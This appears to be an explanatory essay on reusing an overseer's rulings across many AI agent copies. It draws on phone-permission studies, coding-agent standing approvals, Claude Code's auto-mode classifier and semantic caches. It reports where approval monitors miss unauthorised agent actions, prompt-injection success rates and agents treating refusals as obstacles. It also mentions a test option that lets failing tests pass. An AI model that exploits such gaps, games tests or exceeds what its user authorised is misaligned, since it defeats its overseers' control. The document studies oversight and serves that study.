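Suppose 1,000 copies face the same question and an overseer answers it wrongly 2% of the time. If each copy gets a separate answer and the errors are independent, about 20 copies will get a wrong answer, nearly always between 11 and 29. If all the copies share one answer, there is a 98% chance that none of them gets a wrong answer and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is 20 in both cases, but sharing raises the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from that average, from about 4 to 140.

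How much the spread matters depends on how the harms add up. If each mistake does separate harm, the expected harm is the same whether the copies share one answer or get separate ones. If the copies look after 1,000 backups of the same records, separate answers are much safer, because losing 20 backups is a nuisance but losing all of them is a disaster. A shared answer is safer if a single mistake anywhere would be a catastrophe, as in the formal mentor model. The chance of avoiding every mistake is about one in 600 million with separate answers, against 98% with a shared one.

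If the copies use the shared answer one after another and somebody notices an error after 50 uses, the expected number of mistakes falls from 20 to 1. With separate answers, catching one mistake does not correct the other 19. Sharing loses this advantage if all the copies act at once or if nobody is looking for mistakes.

An operator of a fleet can also split the copies into groups and get a separate answer for each. With ten groups of 100 copies, the operator needs ten answers instead of one or 1,000. The expected number of mistakes is still 20, but the chance of 300 or more is below 0.1%. The operator can also give a shared answer to a few copies first and wait to see what happens, much as Waymo sent out its update in stages.

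### Spending the saved time on a better answer

At 30 seconds each, 1,000 separate answers take more than eight hours. When copies share an answer, the overseers can spend much longer on that one answer, which could lower the 2% error rate.

If three reviewers answer independently and the majority decides, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. This reduces the expected number of mistakes among the 1,000 copies from 20 to 1.2 and takes 90 seconds of work in total. Five reviewers would reduce it to 0.08. Having three reviewers answer separately for each of the 1,000 copies would be equally accurate but would take 25 hours.

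A majority vote isn't always the best rule. Wrongly telling a car to wait for a bus causes a short delay, while wrongly telling it to go may kill a child. A car that moves only if two independent operators both say "No" would wrongly pass a bus with active signals in 0.04% of cases, though it would also wait needlessly about twice as often as with one operator. At a single bus, however, the answer can't be shared with the rest of the fleet, so it saves little time to offset the second operator's work.

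All of this depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer is still wrong 2% of the time, but some cases mislead every reviewer and the remaining errors are independent. The table shows the expected number of mistakes among 1,000 copies that share the majority's answer.

| Share of each reviewer's errors that all reviewers make together | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
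|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 20 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 20 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| All | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If all reviewers share half of their errors, a panel of any size will still be wrong at least 1% of the time, and going from three reviewers to five will barely reduce its error rate.

Reviewers tend to make the same mistakes when they see the same unclear picture, read the same badly worded question or have had the same training. A gap in Waymo's training on school buses could therefore affect every operator certified to answer. Waymo says it instantly decertifies an operator who makes a mistake and requires retraining. This may prevent individual slips, but if the picture misled the operator in Novi, it might well have misled the next one too. Reviewers that are copies of one AI model would also tend to make the same mistakes.

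Different evidence would probably help more than additional people. A second operator could view the scene from another camera or a few seconds later. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses, and the same data could help confirm that a vehicle is a school bus on its route.

Testing before release also measures what the cars do rather than what reviewers expect, but finding rare failures takes many tests. In early December, the district provided seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Hafezizadeh said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. If the cars illegally passed one stopped bus in every 1,000 they met, a test with 100 encounters would show no failures 90% of the time. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

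Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the fleet could supply that many encounters within a week or so, but real children would be at the roadside. Replaying recorded encounters in simulation would be safer. It would also let Waymo test an update before any car used it, but only in situations like those it had already recorded.

The November update got more scrutiny than any operator's answer could. Engineers traced the fault, a committee approved the correction, and Waymo validated it before release. But if they were all checking whether cars still drove off because they seemed to be blocking a bus, even careful reviewers could easily have missed a car that misread the lights.

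## Phone permissions: how often a first answer fits later requests

Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its school bus update fits the next stopped bus, but researchers have measured how often a stored answer fits the next case on smartphones. When an app first tries to read a phone's location or text messages, the phone asks the user whether to allow it. The phone then applies that answer whenever the same app requests the same kind of data, whatever the user is doing. Researchers call this ask-on-first-use, and Android adopted it with version 6.0.

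Phone permissions are only an analogy for a fleet, because a phone reuses one person's preference over time, while a fleet reuses an overseer's ruling in different places and often for different users.

### A week with 36 phones

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent modified Android phones to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected data or functions, more than 100,000 per person per day, which is too many to ask the user about each one. In three quarters of cases the user had no sign that the app was running, and the screen was usually off.

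The phones also occasionally took screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, a survey program showed participants some of their own screenshots, told them which data the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have prevented it. Participants wanted to block 35% of the 423 requests they saw. Their most common reasons were that the request seemed unrelated to the app's purpose or that the data was private.

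Participants' answers depended on whether the app was visible, meaning on the screen or giving some other sign of running, such as playing music. They wanted to block 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% of requests from invisible ones.

Some participants judged the same app's use of the same permission twice. Their two answers matched only 51.3% of the time. If people had blocked 35% of requests at random, two answers would have matched about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), so the first answer predicted the second no better than chance. When the app was visible both times or invisible both times, the answers matched 83.5% of the time. A phone could therefore ask once for each combination of app, permission and visibility, which would have meant 29 questions per person that week instead of 16.

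### Asking again on the spot

The survey relied on people's memories of the week. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues instead used phone prompts to ask people about requests that had just happened. They analysed data from 131 people, who took part for 32 days on average. The phones logged 96 million sensitive requests, roughly one every six seconds per participant.

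Once a day, the phone picked a request at random and asked whether the user would have allowed it. Frequent kinds of request were more likely to come up, but the phone asked at most three times about any combination of app, permission and visibility. The 131 participants gave 4,224 answers and refused 60% of the time.

To test ask-on-first-use, the researchers treated each person's first answer about an app and a permission as the stored answer and compared it with that person's later answers about the same pair. For the median participant, the stored answer matched the later ones 84.6% of the time.

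That median combines two groups with very different results. Just over half the participants, whom Wijesekera and colleagues call Defaulters, allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything. Their first answers were right 93.3% of the time, partly because of how the group is defined. The other 47%, the Contextuals, varied their answers with the circumstances, and their first answers were right only 64.5% of the time.

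The researchers also worked out what would have happened if the phone had applied each answer more broadly or more narrowly. All accuracy figures in the table are medians.

| The phone asks once for each | Contextuals | Defaulters | Everyone | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 58.0% | 95.5% | 82.1% | 3.8 |
| App and permission (ask-on-first-use) | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% | 12.3 |
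| App, permission and visibility | 64.3% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 15.8 |
| Foreground app, permission and visibility | 66.7% | 99.0% | 84.6% | 16.9 |

Applying one answer about location to every app, for instance, would have cut the number of questions by more than two thirds and lowered overall accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Most of the added errors would have affected Contextuals, whose error rate would have risen from 35.5% to 42%. An overseer who looks only at the overall figure could easily approve a wide scope that works badly for half the users.

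Adding visibility to the scope made no difference in the second study, although it had made a very large difference in 2015. Visibility still affected Contextuals' answers, which supports the first study's finding that it matters to people. But the second study is probably the better guide, because the 2015 comparison relied on the few cases in which one of 36 people happened to judge the same pair twice, and the survey program had deliberately picked a varied set of requests. Phones now commonly offer to share location only while an app is in use, which makes visibility an explicit part of the answer.

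### From an error rate to a count

One request every six seconds is 14,400 requests a day. If the stored answer is wrong for 15.4% of them, the phone misapplies an answer about 2,200 times a day.

Only some of these errors violate privacy, although Wijesekera and colleagues write that an error rate of this size causes thousands of privacy violations per user per day. By their own figures, ask-on-first-use wrongly allows access in 10% of decisions, or about 1,440 times a day. In the other errors, it refuses access the user would have allowed, which may stop an app from working properly.

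The daily count is rough because it applies the error rate in the sampled questions to all the requests an app makes. An app that requests the user's location thousands of times a day could contribute at most a few answers to the sample. The true count could be much higher than 2,200 if the stored answer for that app is wrong, or much lower if it is right.

The errors may also come from very few answers. With about 12 stored answers per person, a 15% error rate could mean that two answers are wrong nearly all the time. Correcting those two would prevent most of the 2,200 errors. A fleet's operator could likewise prevent many errors by correcting a few answers, if the operator can find the bad ones.

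### A program that predicts the answer

The 2017 study also tested a program that predicts how the user would answer. Its predictions are based on the permission, the time of day, whether the requesting app is visible, which app is in the foreground and how often the user has refused similar requests. The name of the requesting app was a poor predictor, although ask-on-first-use stores its answers by that name.

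The program starts with what it has learned from other people, then asks the new user about each new combination of circumstances as it comes up. After 12 questions, it was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for ask-on-first-use with about the same number of questions. At 14,400 requests a day, that would cut daily errors from about 2,200 to about 460. Because Defaulters are easy to learn, the program needed only nine questions on average to reach its best accuracy.

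These figures are again medians. For Contextuals, the program made 43% fewer errors than ask-on-first-use but was still wrong about 20% of the time. In a more realistic test, the program learned from answers in the order they arrived and was 93.8% accurate on the last fifth of the data.

The program can estimate its confidence in each decision, so the phone could prompt the user whenever confidence is low. After 12 prompts, confidence was high on every decision for 121 of the 131 participants. For the other ten, all Contextuals, it was low on 18% of decisions on average. At one request every six seconds, prompting for all of those would interrupt these participants nearly twice a minute. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest limiting the prompts for such people and accepting more errors.

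All these figures come from answers that had no consequences. Participants were told that refusing would not block anything, so they never had to choose between their privacy and a working app. With real consequences, they would probably have refused less often.

### Other people's answers

One test in the 2017 study is closer to a fleet. The researchers trained the program on 130 participants and had it predict the remaining participant's answers without asking that person anything. Its median accuracy was 66.6%, not much better than refusing every request, which would have matched 60% of all answers. For Contextuals, the median was 56.2%. A version that instead used signs of the person's habits, such as how they locked the screen, reached 75%.

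The phone studies can't supply an error rate for a fleet, which may do better or worse. Whether to share one's location is largely a matter of taste, so there is no reason to expect one person's answer to suit another. A fleet may do better when the answer doesn't depend on which employee started the agent, as when a company's overseer rules that agents may not delete customer records. But it may do worse because its copies work on different projects, with files and systems the overseer has never seen, so their circumstances vary much more than a phone's.

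### Predicting permissions for AI agents

AI agents raise the same problem when they handle personal data. An agent that books a flight may need the user's name, passport and card details, and a different task will need other data that nobody listed in advance. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could answer requests for such data on the user's behalf.

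The participants were 205 people recruited online, who were asked to imagine training a personal assistant. Each saw 20 permission questions from areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that time only. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant asked for something it didn't need.

The prediction program gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. It also finds people who made similar decisions and adds what those people would probably choose. When Wu and colleagues tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, it was right 85.1% of the time.

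It was right 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident, but that covered only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would answer 259 by itself, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave the other 741 to the user. If it answered all 1,000, it would get 149 wrong. Asking the user thus prevents one error for every five or six questions, assuming the user's own answers are right. Asking that often is worthwhile when the request is for a passport number, but not when it is for a favourite film.

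The program's confidence is only a moderately good guide to its accuracy. The two accuracy figures imply that it would be right on about 82% of the requests it leaves to the user. It was least accurate about payment details, where errors are likely to matter most. It predicted 59% of those decisions correctly, compared with all of the decisions about hobbies, and its errors on payment details were usually refusals to share data that people were willing to share.

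The number of remaining questions is probably an underestimate, because the test included only "always share" and "never share" decisions. On average, participants chose one of these for about 45% of requests. For the other 55%, they wanted the agent to ask again next time, so an assistant that respected this would have to ask even if it could predict the answer.

Without any earlier decisions by the user, the program was 66.9% accurate, almost the same as for phones. Since 69% of the decisions in the test were to share, a program that always shared would have been right more often. However, it would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private, whereas the prediction program wrongly shared about 31% of it. Giving the program a user's decisions on just one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

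Commercial agents don't yet give users much choice between these extremes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems, plus five commercial agents. It finds that the commercial agents tend to offer automatic AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control these checks. Most of the commercial agents let users change or withdraw earlier permissions, but few of the systems in the research literature do.

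### Re-asking a random sample

The method of the 2017 study would work for any system that reuses answers. The operator occasionally picks a random case in which a copy used a shared answer and asks the overseer the question as if it were new. The proportion of cases in which the overseer answers differently estimates how often the copies misapply answers. This method also finds errors that produce no queries.

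Suppose copies use shared answers 20,000 times a day. The operator asks the overseer again about 200 of these cases, and the overseer gives a different answer in 30. The estimated error rate is 15%, with a margin of about five percentage points either way, so the copies misapply between 2,000 and 4,000 answers a day. At three minutes per question, the check takes ten hours.

If the fleet grew until it used shared answers two million times a day, 200 questions would still measure the error rate just as precisely. So if the operator cares about the rate, the work of checking, unlike the work of answering, need not grow with the number of copies. But when each error could be a catastrophe, the number of errors matters, and a larger fleet needs more checking. As with the school buses, it takes about 3,000 cases without a mismatch to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000, or 20 errors in the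 20,000 answers. Ruling out 20 errors in two million answers takes about 300,000 such cases.

If the operator re-asks only when a copy seems unsure, the sample will miss cases in which a copy was confident and wrong. A purely random sample will mostly contain common, harmless actions, so the operator could sample rare but dangerous actions, such as deleting files, at a higher rate and report them separately.

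A mismatch may occur because the overseer is inconsistent, rather than because the stored answer failed to fit. The phone studies couldn't separate this inconsistency from a real change in circumstances. The operator can measure it by occasionally asking about exactly the same case twice. If the overseer changes 5% of those answers, a mismatch rate of 6% on reused answers is nothing to worry about.

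A later answer that matches the first doesn't prove that the first was good, because people who consistently overshare will also give matching answers. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants shared the data an agent requested 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the agent needed it.

The overseer should judge the re-asked case without seeing the stored answer, since people may repeat an earlier ruling to be consistent. It also helps to ask some of the questions before the copy acts. An overseer who knows the action has already happened may refuse more readily than one whose refusal would delay the work. The phone users were in a similar position, because their refusals had no effect. Asking about a sample of 200 beforehand would delay only 1% of the 20,000 actions.

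## Standing approvals in coding agents

Coding agents already store and reuse people's answers. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both write and run software on a developer's computer, and both can save a "yes" to one command as permission for later ones. The developer is then an overseer answering copies of an agent, although most developers answer only the copies working on their own tasks.

### How a "yes" becomes a rule

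In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a copy asks to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. The developer can say yes, say no, switch to automatic approval, or say yes and stop all further prompts for `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any text, so the last option approves every command that starts with `npm test`, although the copy asked about only one. A developer who wants a lasting approval for only the exact command has to write that rule by hand.

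Claude Code offers a standing approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. One click can still save up to five rules, because a single command line may join several commands and each gets its own rule.

The range of commands a standing approval covers depends on where the asterisk goes. Approving `git log *` lets copies read a project's history, while approving `git *` lets them use every git command, including those that discard work. `devbox run *` covers even more, because devbox runs whatever command comes next, even one that deletes the whole folder.

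These rules match the text of a command, not its effect. If a copy writes a harmless command in an unusual way, the rule doesn't match and the developer gets a needless query. If the text is the same but the circumstances have changed, the rule still matches, even though the old answer may no longer be right.

Anthropic has limited the second kind of error by interpreting approvals more narrowly than refusals. An approval to edit `src/**` covers only the `src` folder directly inside the current one, whereas a refusal with the same wording covers every folder of that name at any depth. If a file path is a link to another file, an approval applies only if it matches both the link and its target, while a refusal applies if it matches either. A refusal also overrides any approval, however specific.

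Developers can attach a comment to a one-time yes or no, but not to an answer that saves a rule. Other copies will therefore reuse the saved answer without the reason for the approval, which would help in judging later cases.

Codex asks for approval less often to begin with, because it runs commands in a sandbox whose limits the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default settings let Codex edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Mintlify's guide to Codex explains that the developer can then accept a request once, accept identical operations for the rest of the session, or accept and add a lasting rule. Codex drafts this rule from the first words of the command, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Smart Approvals* (2026).

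A lasting rule in Codex may remove the sandbox's limits as well as the approval prompt. OpenAI says its own rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval.

### Which copies get the answer

Claude Code can start subagents, helper copies that each do part of a task within the same session. A developer can also run many sessions in parallel. The table shows where each kind of approval applies. A repository is a project's folder together with its history.

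| Approval in Claude Code | Subagents in the session | Later sessions in the same repository | Other repositories | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yes to file edits for the session | Yes | No | No | No |
| Saved rule for a shell command | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rule in the repository's shared settings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, after they trust the repository |
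| Rule in the user's own settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule from the company's administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A saved command rule also applies in worktrees, extra working copies of a repository that developers often use to keep parallel sessions apart. Anthropic promises this for future sessions, so sessions already running may still prompt for approval.

A developer's answer to a subagent can also apply to the main agent. When a subagent running in the background needs permission, Claude Code shows the prompt in the main session and names the subagent. According to Anthropic, an answer that lasts beyond that one action applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. For example, a developer might let a subagent edit files for the rest of the session because it is only tidying the documentation. The copy that is rewriting the payment code then has the same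 permission.

Subagents usually inherit the session's permission mode as well. If the main session runs with all prompts off, so do its subagents, even if someone set them to a stricter mode. A subagent can't turn off all prompts when the main session still has them on. Parallel sessions are more independent. According to Anthropic, each one starts in a mode that depends on how the developer opened the screen for managing them, and an approval that lasts for one session doesn't apply to the others.

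In Codex, the projects a command approval rule covers depend on where the rule is stored. Simplified Guide's *How to add a command approval rule in Codex* recommends keeping a rule in the user's own folder unless it should be shared with a repository. A rule stored in a repository applies to anyone who works in that repository and trusts it.

A developer can easily withdraw a rule if they know it exists. Claude Code lists every rule with the file it comes from, and deleting a rule takes effect from the agent's next action.

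### One week of test runs

Suppose a developer works in three repositories and runs 20 Claude Code sessions in each over a week, several at a time. Every session runs the tests ten times. Six of those runs use plain `npm test`, and four add something to that command, such as the name of a single test. That makes 600 test runs, or 600 prompts if the developer approves each one by hand. In the other rows, the developer answers one prompt and saves the rule while answering it.

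| Approval | What it newly allows | Prompts that week | Prompts saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run by hand | Only that run | 600 | 0 |
| Exact command, one repository | The repository's test script, whatever it contains at the time | 481 | 119 |
| `npm test *`, one repository | The same script with any additions | 401 | 199 |
| `npm test *`, approved in each of the three repositories | The same in the other two | 3 | 597 |
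| `npm test *`, all projects | The same in every repository the developer ever opens | 1 | 599 |

Even approval of the exact command `npm test` allows more than it appears to, because the command runs whatever the project lists under "test", and a copy with permission to edit files can change both that list and the tests. The version with an asterisk also allows options that change what a test run does, such as one in many JavaScript projects that replaces the expected results with the current ones, so that a failing test passes.

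Approving the command everywhere avoids only two more prompts that week than approving it separately in each repository, and afterwards one more for each new repository. But it also covers projects the developer has never looked at, including one downloaded five minutes ago whose test script could do anything.

Avoiding these 597 prompts matters mainly because the copies spend less time waiting. If the developer takes two minutes on average to notice a prompt, the copies would otherwise wait a total of about 20 hours over the week. The real saving would be slightly smaller, because several sessions might start together in one repository and send their prompts before the developer has answered the first one.

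The choice between approving the command for each repository and approving it for all projects matters more for a whole company. If 1,000 developers each approve the command in three repositories, they answer 3,000 prompts. If they share only 50 repositories, 50 rules in shared settings would replace those prompts, and someone who knows each project could check its rule. An administrator could instead write one rule for the entire company, but it would cover repositories that nobody has checked.

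A standing approval might not spare the same developer any prompts in Codex. OpenAI says test programs run inside the sandbox under its usual limits, so Codex asks for approval only if the tests need something outside it, such as the network. If they don't, a rule that lets them run outside the sandbox would add risk without preventing any prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox first and to keep command rules narrow.

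### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Both figures cover only prompts that people answered, so they exclude actions that a saved rule had already allowed and sessions in which the user had turned prompts off.

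Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate means many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but if 97% of the requests were harmless, someone who read every one carefully would also approve 97%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. However, a plan contains many choices a user might dislike for reasons other than safety, so more rejections don't necessarily mean closer reading.

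The rules people write are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run any program the agent writes. It is unclear whether these last two figures are shares of all users, which would mean nearly everyone who writes a rule allows almost anything, or only of users who wrote rules, which would mean about half do. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

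In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, the share of sessions using full auto-approve rose with experience, to over 40% by a user's 750th session. This rise is harder to interpret. The curve covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and reaching 750 sessions before the study came out took about five a day, so the curve partly compares heavy users with light ones. Anthropic also notes that some users may have been changing the settings to suit themselves, since manual approval was the default.

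The same study looked at agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified human involvement from single actions, and Anthropic can't see whether a person reviews the work later.

### A model that answers for the user

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start by default in auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Saved rules still apply, except those broad enough to let a copy run arbitrary programs. Auto mode also allows file edits inside the project without further checks, since the user can review and undo them later.

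The remaining actions go to a classifier. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful. A slower second check reasons about the blocked actions and lets some of them through. Anthropic tested both checks on actions by its employees' agents and on artificial attempts to leak data.

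| Test | Number of actions | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user had authorised, allowed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks, allowed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check reduces needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through more than twice as many real unauthorised actions. Because the sample included only 52 unauthorised actions, the true share let through could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

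In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly took something the user had said as approval for it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, as consent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

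Subagents make the user's consent harder to judge. A subagent's instructions come from the main agent but look like user messages to the classifier, so whatever the main agent asks for seems authorised. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said, and checks again when the subagent returns its results.

A blocked copy usually looks for a safer way to do the task, so most needless blocks don't lead to queries. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

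Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers had refused. However, the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would.

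A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Codex has a comparable feature called Auto-review, in which a second agent judges requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent trying to finish a task may treat a refusal as one more obstacle. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tested how often instructions hidden in web pages and other content led agents to do serious harm. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against a GPT-5.6 Sol agent with Auto-review and 19.03% without it. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded without it,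 so most of the difference between the companies' results came from the models rather than the approval systems.

Anthropic produced or commissioned all these figures, and it sells an agent that is worth more if it needs less attention. Its engineers describe auto mode more cautiously than the August announcement does. They call it a big improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

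### Fewer prompts or more chances to notice

People who favour broad approvals argue that constant prompts teach users to click without reading, and that users would judge requests better if they saw only a few important ones. The tester study gives this some support. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

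The argument against broad approvals is that a prompt gives the developer a chance to notice a change. `npm test` may be harmless for months, until a colleague connects the tests to the real customer database. A saved rule will then let the next run go ahead without anyone reviewing it.

The testers' refusal rates can be used to compare the two effects. Suppose copies attempt 100 dangerous actions over a year. If the developer gets so many prompts that they refuse only 5% of dangerous requests, they stop five. A broad approval removes enough prompts to bring the refusal rate back to 17%, but lets through every dangerous action it covers. If it covers ten of the 100, the developer stops about 15 of the other 90. If it covers 80, the developer stops only three or four. On these numbers, the approval does more good than harm as long as it covers fewer than about 70 of the dangerous actions.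 A rule for `npm test *` probably covers far fewer than that, but a rule that allows any Python program could easily cover more.

At least 83 of the 100 dangerous actions go ahead in every version of this example, so prompts alone give an owner little protection. A sandbox works as well on the fiftieth command as on the first. Stored approvals are also a security weakness that people have already exploited.

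Anthropic's figures don't measure how often a saved command rule gives a different answer from the one the developer would give now. On phones, this error affected about 15% of decisions. Asking again would help only if the developer could see what had changed. In the database example, the prompt would still show `npm test`, so the developer would probably approve it as usual.

The change is much easier to see when a copy runs the tests in a new repository for the first time. Approving the command separately in each repository keeps the prompt for that first run and avoids nearly all the others. Developers can also require a prompt for actions that are hard to undo. In Claude Code, they can allow every git command but add a rule that requires approval before `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server. The stricter rule takes priority, so the copies can commit their work freely but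 have to ask before sharing it.

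## Reusing stored answers under an error limit: the vCache system

The saved rules in coding agents match the text of a command, so a copy that words the same command differently has to ask again. A semantic cache matches questions by meaning. Companies use these caches to reuse a language model's answer when someone rewords an old question, which avoids running the model again. Because the caches store a model's answers and not an overseer's rulings, they are only an analogy for a fleet that shares an overseer's answers. But both require deciding whether an old answer fits a new question, and researchers have measured how often semantic caches get this wrong.

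The cache first uses a small model to turn a new question into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cache then finds the stored question with the closest embedding and scores the similarity of the two questions, where 1 is a perfect match. If the score reaches a set threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise it runs the language model and stores the new question and answer.

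### One threshold for every question

*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?", which share an answer despite their different wording. "What is the capital of Kenya?" differs from the second question by one word but needs a different answer. A similarity threshold low enough to match the two Canada questions could easily match the Kenya question with "What is the capital of Canada?" too.

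This happens with real questions too. *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) describes a question that asked whether a review of a crime drama was friendly. The closest stored question contained another crime drama review with much the same vocabulary, but one review was positive and the other negative. Conversely, *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) reports a similarity score of only 0.89 for "best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight", although a human reviewer judged that one answer serves both. A cache with a threshold of 0.97 would run the model again.

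Schroeder and colleagues checked matches among 45,000 classification questions. The average similarity was almost the same whether the stored answer was right (0.84) or wrong (0.85), and the best threshold varied from 0.71 to 1 between stored questions. These results probably exaggerate the overlap somewhat, because a match can be checked only when the system requests a fresh answer, which it does mostly in doubtful cases.

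A fixed threshold also gets worse as the store fills up, because more questions then have a close neighbour, whether or not its answer is right. Of 150,000 search questions, 1.7% got a wrong answer even with a threshold of 0.99. A growing fleet that keeps adding answers to a common store would have the same problem.

### How vCache decides

vCache has a separate decision rule for each stored question. The user sets an error limit δ, such as 1%. For each new question, the system works as follows:

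1. It finds the nearest stored question and the similarity s.
2. It looks up that stored question's record, which lists earlier questions that had it as their nearest match, how similar they were, and whether the stored answer was right for them.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the record, 1/(1 + e^(−γ(s − t))), which estimates the chance that the stored answer is right at each similarity. This chance is 50% when s equals t, and γ sets how steeply it rises.
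4. Because the record may be short, it uses a pessimistic version of the curve to get a cautious estimate, α.
5. It reuses the stored answer with probability δ/(1 − α), or always if that exceeds 1. Otherwise it runs the model.
6. If it ran the model, it compares the fresh answer with the stored one and adds the result to the record. If the two disagree, it stores the new question and answer as a separate item.

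With a 1% error limit, vCache always reuses a stored answer if α is 99%. If α is 95%, it reuses the answer one time in five. At most 5% of those reused answers are wrong, so at most 1% of such questions get a wrong answer.

Because the choice is random, vCache sometimes reuses an answer that is probably wrong. If α is 50%, it still reuses the answer 2% of the time. That does little harm in a search engine, but a copy that followed the same rule would sometimes delete a folder without asking when the earlier approval had only a 50% chance of applying. An operator could prevent this by making copies always ask when α is below some minimum, which would reduce reuse only slightly.

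### What the guarantee covers

Schroeder and colleagues prove that for any new question, the probability that vCache returns an answer that agrees with what the model would have answered is at least 1 − δ. The model's own errors don't count toward the limit δ. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cache of this type on hard questions, and the model was correct 37.9% of the time by itself and 37.7% with the cache. The cache hardly reduced accuracy, but most answers were still wrong. With an overseer, the limit would likewise cover disagreement with the overseer, not the overseer's mistakes.

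The proof assumes that questions arrive independently from a source that doesn't change, and that the S-shaped curve correctly describes every stored question. Much of the reuse depends on the second assumption. In a run that Schroeder and colleagues examined, the stored question with the longest record had 42 observations. Even if the stored answer had been right all 42 times, that record alone would show only that its error rate is probably below 7%, and a 1% limit would then permit reuse about one time in seven. vCache can reuse answers more often because the curve implies that very close matches are safer than the record as a whole suggests. The two longest records did look roughly S-shaped, but that is weak evidence about stored questions with only five observations.

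The 1 − δ in the guarantee is also an average over vCache's random choices and all the questions that might arrive with the same nearest stored question and the same similarity. Suppose copies of an agent want to delete 10,000 build folders, and the cache matches all these requests equally well to one that the overseer approved. In 100 of the folders, a colleague keeps the only copy of some results. The stored "yes" is right for 99% of the requests, so a cache with a 1% limit could reuse it every time, and the copies would delete all 100 of those folders.

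A case-by-case guarantee would limit the risk for each folder. The mentor model has one, provided that its similarity assumption holds.

A limit on the average error rate across all questions offers less protection than vCache's limit. A system could answer 100,000 questions with an error rate of 0.5% and still be wrong about all 500 that concern payments. vCache keeps a separate record for each stored item, which should prevent this if payment questions have their own stored items, because the errors would soon show up in those records.

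### Reuse and error rates

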